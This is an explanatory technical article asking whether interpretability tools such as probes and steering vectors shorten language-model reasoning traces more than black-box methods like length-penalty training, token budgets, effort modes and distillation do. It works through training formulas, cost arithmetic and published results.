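# Does interpretability make reasoning models more efficient than black-box engineering already does?

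## Why reasoning models waste tokens, and what it means for a method to add something

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its final answer. In the trace, the model typically restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. Reasoning models do much better than ordinary language models on mathematics, programming and science. They also cost more to run, because the traces are long and much of their text has no effect on the answer.

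Researchers have proposed many ways to cut that text. Some work from outside the model, through prompts, token limits or training rewards. Others use tools from interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, to read or change the numbers inside the network while it runs. It is fairly easy to show that an interpretability tool can shorten a trace, but harder to show that it removes text an outside method would have left in place.

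### What a token costs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token takes another pass through the network. Longer traces therefore take more computing and more time. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model can generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI charges for these tokens as output even though customers never see them, and Anthropic's *migration guide* describes the same practice.

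Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists output tokens at $40 per million, five times the price of input tokens. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 40 cents, and a million such requests cost $400,000 for the reasoning alone. A method that removed a quarter of those tokens would save $100,000.

Response time closely follows the number of tokens generated, at least on average. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) ran a small reasoning model in a standard serving engine and found that mean response time fell in proportion to the tokens generated. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, call response time the essential goal in real applications, but note that most papers leave it out because it depends so heavily on hardware, software and model size. Studies usually report token counts instead.

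### How training on correct answers lengthens traces

Reasoning models learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes a trace and an answer, a verifier scores the result, and a weight update makes successful traces more likely.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes such training in detail. It rewarded its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, for a correct final answer, such as a number that matches the solution or code that passes its tests, and for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The reward did not depend on the reasoning's content or length, though responses were capped at 32,768 tokens, a limit DeepSeek doubled late in training. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics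 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

Some of this growth is useful. On a hard problem a second look can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the reward then reinforces second looks. But answers to easy questions lengthen as well, and the arithmetic of the training algorithm makes that rather puzzling. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

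$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

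Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, tracked such questions, which the model already solved on every attempt when training began. The answers still grew longer, on both training and held-out questions. Words like "wait" and "however", which often open a new stretch of reasoning, also became more common on both easy and hard questions, especially the hard ones. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit of checking that helps on hard problems carries over to easy ones. Their evidence for this mechanism is a correlation between word counts and answer lengths. However, the zero advantages are strong evidence against the most obvious alternative, that training directly rewarded longer answers to the easy questions.

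The training formula itself may cause models to waste tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that GRPO divides each response's training signal by the response's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the per-token penalty of one with 1,000 tokens, so the model drifts toward long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and performance held up.

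Researchers have not settled how much of the general growth in length this bias explains. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the contributions of correct and wrong answers mostly balance within a GRPO training step, so the bias has little effect there and matters more in GSPO, a related algorithm. Whichever cause matters more, a developer can act on both by changing the training procedure, without looking inside the network.

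### Overthinking in one example

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after the model could already give its final answer. To detect it, researchers interrupt the trace, close the reasoning themselves and ask for an immediate answer, called a trial answer.

Dong and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The question concerns two people, Darrell and Allen, whose ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and it asks for Allen's age ten years from now. One part of the ratio is 162 ÷ 18 = 9 years, so Allen is 99 and will be 109. The model wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning. Trial answers along the way came out as follows:

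| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

From token 512 onward, the answer was correct and did not change at any later check, so the second half of the trace only confirmed it. Zhu and Li describe a measure of the share of tokens a model has used when it first reaches the correct answer, which here is at most 48%. The example is not extreme. Dong and colleagues report from earlier work that, on mathematics benchmarks, the trial answer typically stops changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps.

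It is clear only in hindsight that half of the text was wasted. The first two trial answers both give Allen's present age, 99, so a rule that stopped once two successive answers matched would have returned that number. A rule that stopped at token 256 would have returned 112. On another question, the same kind of rechecking might have caught a real error.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) describes evidence that reflection during a trace mostly confirms what the model had already concluded, and that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. It also reports that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. These findings are about averages, and the practical difficulty is telling, partway through a particular trace, whether the answer has settled. Looking inside the network might help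 with that.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token the model processes, each layer produces a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. The last one determines the probabilities of the next token, while the earlier ones can carry information that never appears in the text. For example, Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encode in their hidden states whether their answer is correct, but don't use that signal reliably and keep checking.

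A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one for settled answers, a researcher collects traces on questions with known solutions, records the activation $h$ at many points in each trace, and labels each point by whether a trial answer there was correct. The next step is to fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ estimates the probability of a correct answer, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. In use, the software ends the trace once this probability passes a threshold. Dong and colleagues built a classifier along these lines, trained to predict whether stopping is safe, that needs only one trial answer, at the point where it stops. (Their paper uses the word "probe" for the trial answers themselves.) A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activations,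 but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector changes activations instead of reading them. One common recipe takes the average activation over passages where the model rechecks its work and subtracts the average over passages where it just carries out a calculation. The difference $v$ points from calculating toward rechecking. During generation, the software replaces each activation $h$ at a chosen layer with $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the vector captures this difference well, the model rechecks less. Hu and colleagues report that execution, reflection and changes of approach occupy separate directions in activation space, and that steering toward execution suppresses excess deliberation. In one study they cover, however, steering too hard could return the model to its original behaviour. Steering adds negligible computation, and nobody has to decide where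 to cut the trace because the model finishes it on its own.

### Where the line falls

An interpretability-derived method reads or changes activations, or edits a model's weights based on a finding about them. A black-box method uses only prompts, outputs, output probabilities, rewards or training examples. The two differ in the information they use, not in the part of the model they affect. For example, reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer responses, changes activations throughout the network, but it is a black-box method because no one examines activations to design or run it.

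Rules that use output probabilities are the borderline case. Early-exit methods stop the reasoning when some signal suggests that the answer is settled. Several of them ask the model for a trial answer and stop if it gave that answer's tokens a high probability. These probabilities are part of the model's output, some commercial services return them, and a developer can use them without knowing how the network works. One could still say that such a rule looks inside the model at the very last step, because a fixed calculation produces the probabilities from the final activation. Dong and colleagues, however, separate them from hidden states when sorting existing early-exit rules by what each one uses.

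Treating these rules as black-box holds interpretability to a stricter standard, because reclassifying them as interpretability would make its contribution look larger without any new result. A few published methods come in two versions, one that compares successive trial answers and one that learns from activations, so each version has to be classified separately.

### The counterfactual increment

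The counterfactual increment of an interpretability-derived method is its saving minus the saving of the best black-box method, at the same accuracy loss and with all costs counted:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{internal}} - S_{\text{black-box}}, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{c}{c_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $c$ is the average cost per question with the method in place, and $c_{\text{full}}$ is the cost when the model reasons to the end. The increment is counterfactual because it compares the method with what a developer would otherwise have used. It is negative when the black-box method saves more. Dong and colleagues compute a quantity of the same form for a learned stopping rule, using a static budget (one fixed token limit for every question) as the baseline. The best black-box method is at least as hard to beat. The increment also bears on capability spillover, the extent to which research done for safety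 or understanding also makes AI systems more capable or cheaper.

A saving measured against unshortened reasoning supplies only $S_{\text{internal}}$. The other term can be large. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, a static budget alone saved about a fifth of the generated tokens on average, and it requires no classifier or access to activations. Unshortened reasoning is also not what most customers would otherwise pay for. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, its models decide for each request whether to reason and how much, and the customer can lower the amount further with an effort setting. A reported 30% saving against full traces is therefore not enough to tell whether a method is valuable or just a more complicated way to do what a token limit does.

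The subtraction is meaningful only if the two methods lose the same amount of accuracy. Any method can save nearly all the reasoning tokens if errors don't count, since a model that answers immediately uses none. Average accuracy can also hide harm, because stopping early makes some right answers wrong but occasionally preserves a right answer that further reasoning would have changed. If each happens on 5% of questions, average accuracy stays the same even though one user in twenty gets a worse answer. Dong and colleagues therefore limit the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly and early exit does not. The drop in accuracy can never exceed that share. In about half of their settings, the better of the two methods changed at least once as they relaxed the limit.

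Trial answers also use tokens. In the age question, each took four or five. A rule that produced one at every point in the table and stopped at token 768 would generate 768 + 28 = 796 tokens, 25% fewer than the 1,065 for full reasoning with its final answer. This assumes that the serving software keeps the processed reasoning in memory. If it doesn't, the operator has to resend the question and the reasoning so far for each trial answer, and again each time the trace resumes.

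Under Dong and colleagues' cost formula, with re-sent text priced at a quarter of output, the re-sent reasoning adds the equivalent of 832 output tokens, before counting the question. The total is 1,628, about 53% more than letting the model finish. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, re-sent text costs a fifth as much as output, or one two-hundredth as much if it is already cached. The same rule can therefore save money on one system and lose it on another. A probe that reads activations avoids most of these requests, so a comparison that ignores their price leaves out one of the probe's advantages.

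Any comparison should also count the resources used in training. A probe requires labelled questions and recorded traces, and fine-tuning a model requires far more computing than fitting a small classifier. Training happens once, so it matters less as the number of requests grows. Dong and colleagues estimate that their learned rule, where it beat the static budget, took between 330 and 5,210 requests to save as many tokens as its training data had used. That number is negligible for a large AI developer, but it could determine whether the method is worthwhile for a hospital or a small firm running its own model on a narrow task, especially if someone has to write the correct answers by hand.

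Differences in problem difficulty probably cause the most confusion when readers compare figures across papers. Dong and colleagues found that a static budget saved 34% of tokens on grade-school arithmetic and 4% on graduate-level science questions, with the same model and the same limit on lost answers. Two papers could report those two numbers for the same method. On hard questions, the model often settles on an answer late, which leaves less to cut. But some questions are so hard that the model gets them wrong even after reasoning to the end, and cutting those short loses no correct answers. A test set with many such questions can make a crude limit look better than it is. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to use the same questions and the same model.

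Suppose a black-box method saves 25% of the tokens and an internal method saves 30%, at the same accuracy loss. Even if this comparison is fair, it doesn't show what would happen if a developer used both.

Suppose first that the two methods remove the same tokens, so that the 30 cut by the internal method include all 25 cut by the black-box method. Running both leaves 70 tokens, so a developer who already has the black-box method goes from 75 tokens to 70, a reduction of 6.7%. Now suppose that the methods remove tokens independently, so that the internal method cuts 30% of whatever text remains. Running both then leaves 75 × 0.7 = 52.5 tokens, a reduction of 30% for the same developer. The difference between the two methods used separately is 5 percentage points in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by comparing one method with the other. The combination, however, saves 5 points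 more than the black-box method alone in the first case and 22.5 points more in the second. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires running the methods together and measuring accuracy again, because the accuracy losses can also add up.

There is some reason to expect interpretability and black-box methods to save many of the same tokens. In the age question, a limit of 512 tokens and a perfect probe would both cut nearly the same text, the confirmation that follows the correct answer. A steering vector that suppressed false starts earlier in the trace would remove different tokens, so nearly all of its saving might add to the limit's. But if a developer has already trained a model not to recheck settled answers, most of the text a stopping rule could remove is probably already gone.

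## Training models to reason briefly: length penalties, effort levels and distillation

Reinforcement learning on correct answers makes reasoning traces long, but adding a length penalty to the reward makes the same training favour short correct answers over long ones. The developers of several large open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) have published training recipes that include a length penalty, and a method derived from interpretability has to improve on those recipes' results.

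### Subtracting a length cost

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed one of the first such rewards for reasoning models. For a question $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] \left(1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \mu_x}{s_x}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same question, $\sigma$ again maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, because the reward for a correct answer is always more than $1 - \alpha$ and the reward for a wrong answer is always 0.

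Training then compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses to that question. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and the model answers a question four times:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | +0.37 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.85 | +0.23 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | −0.90 |

The correct responses average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of about 816. The longest is 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, so its reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.85. All three correct responses become more likely, the shortest slightly more than the others. As long as the model sometimes gets the question wrong, correctness matters much more than length.

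Without the wrong response, the three advantages would be +0.08, 0 and −0.08, and length alone would decide which responses training reinforces. The penalty thus provides a training signal on questions the model always gets right, which a plain correctness reward does not. Because the formula compares each response only with others to the same question, a solution to a competition problem is not penalized for being longer than the solution to a simple arithmetic problem.

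GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the all-correct group, this would produce advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the same numbers with $\alpha = 0.02$, so the developer would lose control over the strength of the penalty on easy questions. Arora and Zanette left the division out. When they put it back, response length fell quickly and accuracy fell with it.

They tested the reward on two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. Much of the research on shorter reasoning uses these two R1-Distill models. Training used 3,200 mathematics questions and ran for 100 steps, which took about 20 hours on four or eight processors. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 7B model's responses on the MATH benchmark shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point. With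 $\alpha = 0.2$, its responses on the 2024 AIME shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by two points.

The savings were largest on easy questions. Compared with the same training without a length penalty ($\alpha = 0$), a penalty of 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 22% on AIME. The baseline matters because training at $\alpha = 0$ had already shortened responses on MATH and AIME. Arora and Zanette suspect this is because the R1-Distill models had only been trained to copy R1's traces and had never gone through reinforcement learning. If so, part of the saving that papers report on these models comes from finishing their training, and a length penalty would save less on a model that has already had full reinforcement learning.

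Arora and Zanette tried two simpler kinds of training. They fine-tuned the models on the shortest correct response out of eight, and separately trained them to prefer the shortest correct response to the longest. Both methods seemed to do worse than cutting the original model off at a token limit.

### Truncation, with a better training algorithm

Penalties like this one usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and many researchers have responded by designing more elaborate ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argue in *DLER* that the main problem is the training algorithm rather than the penalty. They used the simplest penalty available, which gives zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens, even a correct one, and fixed the training algorithm instead.

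Truncation makes rewards noisy, especially early in training, when the limit cuts off many responses that would have reached a correct answer. GRPO's rescaling within each group of responses makes the noise worse. Liu, Dong and colleagues rescaled over the whole batch of questions instead, and this change alone recovered around 3% in accuracy on AIME with responses of about the same length.

The algorithm also blocks updates that would change a token's probability by more than a set threshold in one step. Only about 1% of tokens reach this threshold, but many are words like "wait" and "alternatively", which open new lines of reasoning. Without those updates, the model settled too early on a narrow range of responses, so the team raised the threshold for increases in probability.

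DLER's last fix is to discard questions on which the model scores zero or full marks in all 16 attempts, and to draw new ones until the batch is full. At the start of training, the model scored zero every time on nearly half the questions, mostly because every attempt ran too long. Later, it scored full marks every time on close to 40% of them. In one run, responses levelled off at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit, which Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute to these easy questions.

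With all the repairs in place, the 7B R1-Distill model's average response fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 across five mathematics benchmarks, a 69% cut, and its accuracy rose slightly on every one. The average time for a single AIME response fell from 93 seconds to 24. Other published penalties, used with the same training recipe, gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy but did not improve on truncation overall. The 69% cut is a demanding baseline for any other method on this model, since truncation needs only a token limit and a well-tuned algorithm.

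Much of the text that DLER removed came from failed attempts. On AIME, the original model averaged 245 reasoning steps when its answer was correct and 736 when it was wrong. After training, the averages were 108 and 131. This saving differs from the one in the age question, where the model confirmed an answer it already had. A model that is failing on a hard problem may never settle on an answer, so a stopping rule that waits for one could let it run to the end.

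Liu, Dong and colleagues also applied the recipe to a stronger model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B, using public questions because they assumed no access to the model's original training data. Responses became about 55% shorter, but accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, shrinking them by 30% and adding them to the original model. Responses were still 46% shorter than the original model's. Although this procedure edits weights directly, it is still a black-box method because it selects changes by size and uses no finding about what the weights do.

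### Training a model to choose whether to think

DLER makes every trace shorter, but on some questions the model doesn't need a trace. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the 7B R1-Distill model answer directly by closing its reasoning block before it had written anything. The model did about as well as with full reasoning on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH500, a 500-question version of MATH, but its accuracy on AIME fell from 53.5% to 24.2%.

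AdaptThink trains the model to make this choice for itself. The advantage of a response is

$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no reasoning}] + R(x,y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's success rate on the question, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for skipping the reasoning. With $\delta = 0.05$, suppose the model solves a question 90% of the time with reasoning and 87% without. Skipping is worth 0.87 + 0.05 = 0.92 on average, so training favours it. If the success rate without reasoning were 60%, reasoning would win easily. The bonus is in effect the amount of accuracy that the developer will give up on a question to avoid a trace.

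A reasoning model almost never skips its reasoning unprompted, so ordinary training would have no examples of skipping to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the training responses to end the reasoning immediately and the other half to begin with a word that starts it. In a comparison run without this step, the 1.5B model's responses on MATH500 shrank only to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again.

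The trained 7B model skipped reasoning on 99.6% of GSM8K questions, 77% of MATH500 and 6% of AIME. Average length fell by 40%, and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The accuracy gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, because the smaller model gained 5.5 points and became 33% shorter with no bonus. With a bonus of $\delta = 0.05$, it became 53% shorter but gained only 2.4 points, so the extra shortening reduced the accuracy gain by about three points.

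The result for the 7B model also changed when Liu, Dong and colleagues tested it. The published AdaptThink model scored below the original on four of five benchmarks. On AIME, it scored 53.1% against the original's 55.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured 55.6% against 53.5%. Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at 16,000 tokens, while Liu, Dong and colleagues allowed 32,000. The original model averages over 13,000 tokens on AIME under the higher limit, so a fair number of its responses probably run past 16,000 and would count as wrong under the lower one. A model trained to be brief loses fewer answers this way, which may explain much of the reversal. Any method that shortens reasoning, including one that reads activations, looks better than it should when the token limit cuts off responses from the model it is compared with.

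Training the 7B version of AdaptThink, a small model by commercial standards, took 28 hours on 32 processors, or about 900 processor-hours.

### Overfitting to short solutions

A model trained under a fixed token limit can lose the ability to use a larger one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls this length-overfitting. Models that Moonshot AI trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens on complex problems and fell back on truncated reasoning. For a developer, this is worse than wasting tokens, because customers pay for reasoning models mainly to solve hard problems.

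Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, switches the length limit on and off during training. Every $m$ steps, training changes from one of these rewards to the other:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{acc}(x) < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ |y| \le b(x)\big] & \text{budgeted phase} \\ r(x,y) & \text{standard phase} \end{cases}$$

In the budgeted phase, a correct response keeps its reward $r$ if it fits within the budget $b(x)$ or if the model's average success on the question, $\text{acc}(x)$, is still below a threshold $\lambda$. The budget therefore applies only to questions the model can already solve fairly reliably. In the standard phase, the model may write up to the usual maximum length, and long solutions to hard problems earn full reward again.

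Moonshot sets a separate token budget for each question. At the start of training, it samples several responses and sets the budget at a chosen percentile of the correct responses' lengths. If the correct responses had 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 15,000 tokens, the last two would exceed a budget near the middle, but the model would already have answered correctly within it. The budget stays fixed for the rest of training.

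In Moonshot's tests on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% on average with a negligible effect on benchmark scores. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers to science and general-knowledge questions, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of brevity.

This figure is less than half of DLER's 69%, but it is more informative about models that people use, because K2 Thinking was a large, finished product, while the R1-Distill models had never had reinforcement learning. Kimi models also seem to have had room for further cuts. On the 2025 AIME, Kimi K2.5 averaged 25,000 tokens and scored 96.1%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15,000 and scored 95.0%. The comparison is rough because companies divide text into tokens differently, but the gap is large.

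### Several effort levels in one model

Developers have increasingly trained a single model to reason at several lengths, because no one length suits every customer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes. Non-think answers directly, Think High writes an ordinary reasoning trace, and Think Max writes a longer one. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for these modes, with different length penalties and context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once). Think Max got a weaker penalty and a longer window. DeepSeek has not published the penalty formula.

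To select Think Max, the software also adds an instruction to the prompt demanding maximum effort with "no shortcuts permitted". The instruction works because the model was trained to respond to it in a particular way. The same sentence would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model, according to Raschka (2026) in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a guide to the technical reports of several open-weight models.

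DeepSeek's scores for the larger V4 model, in per cent, indicate what the extra reasoning buys:

| | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window in these tests (tokens) | 8K | 128K | 384K |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
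| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |

Think Max scores at most about a point higher than Think High on the first three tests, but eleven points higher on Apex. A customer who knows which kind of question is coming can save a lot just by choosing the right mode. Other methods are therefore mainly useful when nobody knows in advance how hard a question is.

Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, replaces the three modes with a scale. Raschka reports that each training prompt contained an effort value $e$ between 0 and 1, and that the cost of a token depended on it. The company has not disclosed the exact reward, but the simplest version would be

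$$R(x,y,e) = r(x,y) - \lambda(e)\,|y|$$

with a high token cost $\lambda$ at low effort and a low one at high effort. If $\lambda$ were 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 0.01, so they would be worth writing only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. At ten times that cost, they would have to raise it by more than ten. A reward of this form would teach the model to go on for as long as the expected gain covers the price, and the effort value would set the price.

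Other developers teach the levels largely by example. In a stage called Thinking Mode Fusion, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a mixture of responses with full reasoning traces and responses with empty reasoning blocks. Flags in the prompts indicated which kind of response to give, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the association. Raschka notes that Qwen3 could then also answer from a trace that the software had cut off partway, although Alibaba had not trained it to do so.

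NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer even when its reasoning is cut off. It truncated ordinary reasoning traces at random points and kept their original final answers. It excluded the marker that closes the reasoning from the training loss, so the model learned to answer after an outside limit had stopped it but did not learn to stop at random points itself. For Nemotron's medium-effort mode, NVIDIA used a different set of examples, generated by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B at its own medium setting. It then refined the mode with length-adjusted rewards on about 2.5% of the prompts in reinforcement learning. A developer can thus copy part of another company's work on efficiency by training on its model's outputs.

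Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, has the most elaborate of these recipes. According to Raschka, Moonshot first estimates a token budget for each problem and trains a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lowers the budget to produce the high- and low-effort specialists. It does this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which makes nine specialists. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an independent commentary, gives the same count. When Moonshot AI announced the model in *Kimi K3* (2026), it made maximum effort the default and said the low and high settings would come later.

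On simple checkable tasks, K3's reward is unusually harsh about length. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over the budget earns −1. The published rewards differ widely in how they treat a correct answer that is too long:

| Method | Correct and short | Correct but too long | Wrong but short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative penalty with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0 |
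| DLER | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toggle, budgeted phase, on a question the model usually solves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The relative penalty defines "short" and "too long" as shorter and longer than the average correct response. Under that reward, a model always earns a higher reward by continuing to work if the work will lead to a correct answer. K3's reward instead favors guessing when the model is about to exceed its budget. This incentive may be acceptable in a low-effort mode, where the customer has asked for speed, and it is one reason to keep a separate specialist for maximum effort.

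### Merging the specialists by distillation

Nine separate models would be awkward to serve, and customers would have to switch between them. DeepSeek and Moonshot both combine their specialists into one model with on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, which produced the R1-Distill models, a student model trains on text that a teacher model has written. The student sees only situations the teacher reached, so it gets no practice recovering from mistakes the teacher would not make.

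In on-policy distillation, the student writes the traces. At every token, the training software computes the probabilities that a teacher would have given to each possible next token, and moves the student's probabilities toward them. In DeepSeek-V4, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}$$

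where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th teacher, $w_i$ is that teacher's weight, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the student and the teacher agree, and grows as the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

Suppose the student has reached an answer and gives a probability of 0.6 to "wait" and 0.4 to the marker that ends the reasoning. A low-effort teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9, and a high-effort teacher gives 0.7 and 0.3. The student's divergence is 0.75 from the low-effort teacher and 0.02 from the high-effort teacher. The software uses the teacher that matches the effort level in the prompt, so training pushes the student strongly toward stopping at this point if the level is low and barely changes it if the level is high. Over many prompts, the student learns to behave like the teacher for the requested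 level, and a single set of weights covers all the levels.

DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and says that the student learns from the one relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem. As Raschka points out, DeepSeek does not explain exactly how it assigned teachers to effort modes. For stability, it compares the student's and teacher's full sets of probabilities, over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Another version of the method needs less compute because it compares them only on the token the student wrote, but DeepSeek found this too noisy.

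Storing that many probabilities for every position would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's final hidden states and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. This black-box method therefore stores activations, but nobody interprets them, and the student trains only on the teachers' output probabilities.

### Hard problems, and the missing stopping point

Averages across benchmarks tend to understate the accuracy lost to shorter reasoning, because the model can answer most benchmark questions quickly. In AdaptThink's smaller model, raising the bonus $\delta$ from 0 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by two points on GSM8K and by eight on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the 7B model with DAST, an earlier method that trains models to prefer shorter responses, depending on the question's difficulty. The retrained model lost about one point on GSM8K and eight on AIME.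 Arora and Zanette saw accuracy drop more at $\alpha = 0.4$ than at weaker settings, and think length fell too quickly for the model to adapt.

Most of the recipes include some protection for hard questions. Toggle uses an accuracy threshold, and a later version of DLER allows 2,000 tokens on questions the model usually solves and 4,000 on the rest. All of these protections rely on estimates of difficulty made during training, and after training the model has to infer a question's difficulty on its own.

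A deeper limitation is that each trace receives a single reward. In the worked example above, the 1,000-token response had an advantage of +0.37, and Arora and Zanette's algorithm applies that number to every token in the response. GRPO does the same with its own advantages. In the age question, the model settled on 109 by token 512 but continued to token 1,060. If another attempt reached 109 and stopped at token 600, training would reinforce all 600 of its tokens, including any false starts. If every attempt was correct, training would also discourage all 1,060 tokens of the longer attempt, including the calculation that found the answer.

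Over thousands of attempts, much of this cancels out. Useful steps appear in both short and long correct responses, while needless rechecking appears mostly in the long ones, so the model learns a general tendency to recheck less. But the reward doesn't identify the token at which the answer settled, so the model may still recheck a settled answer in one trace and skip a necessary check in the next. AdaptThink avoids part of the problem by making one decision before the trace begins, whereas an early-exit rule can use everything the model has written so far.

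On-policy distillation gives a separate signal at every token, as the "wait" example showed. But the teacher learned when to stop through reinforcement learning with one reward per trace. Distillation can therefore pass on when a specialist stops, but it adds no independent information about whether the answer has settled. That information has to come from trial answers taken during the reasoning, the model's confidence in them, or its activations.

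## Shortening reasoning from outside: token budgets, prompts and output confidence

A developer can also shorten traces after training. The software that runs the model can cut the trace off at a token limit, add an instruction to the prompt, block certain words, or end the trace once the model gives a trial answer with high probability. These methods don't change the weights or read activations.

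### Cutting the trace at a fixed limit

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, which sets a maximum or minimum length for the reasoning trace. When the trace reaches the maximum, the software appends the marker that closes the reasoning, and the model answers from what it has written so far. To enforce a minimum, the software blocks the closing marker and appends "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

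Extending traces this way raised the score of the paper's 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The gain levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Because extensions lengthen the trace, only the maximum token limit helps save tokens.

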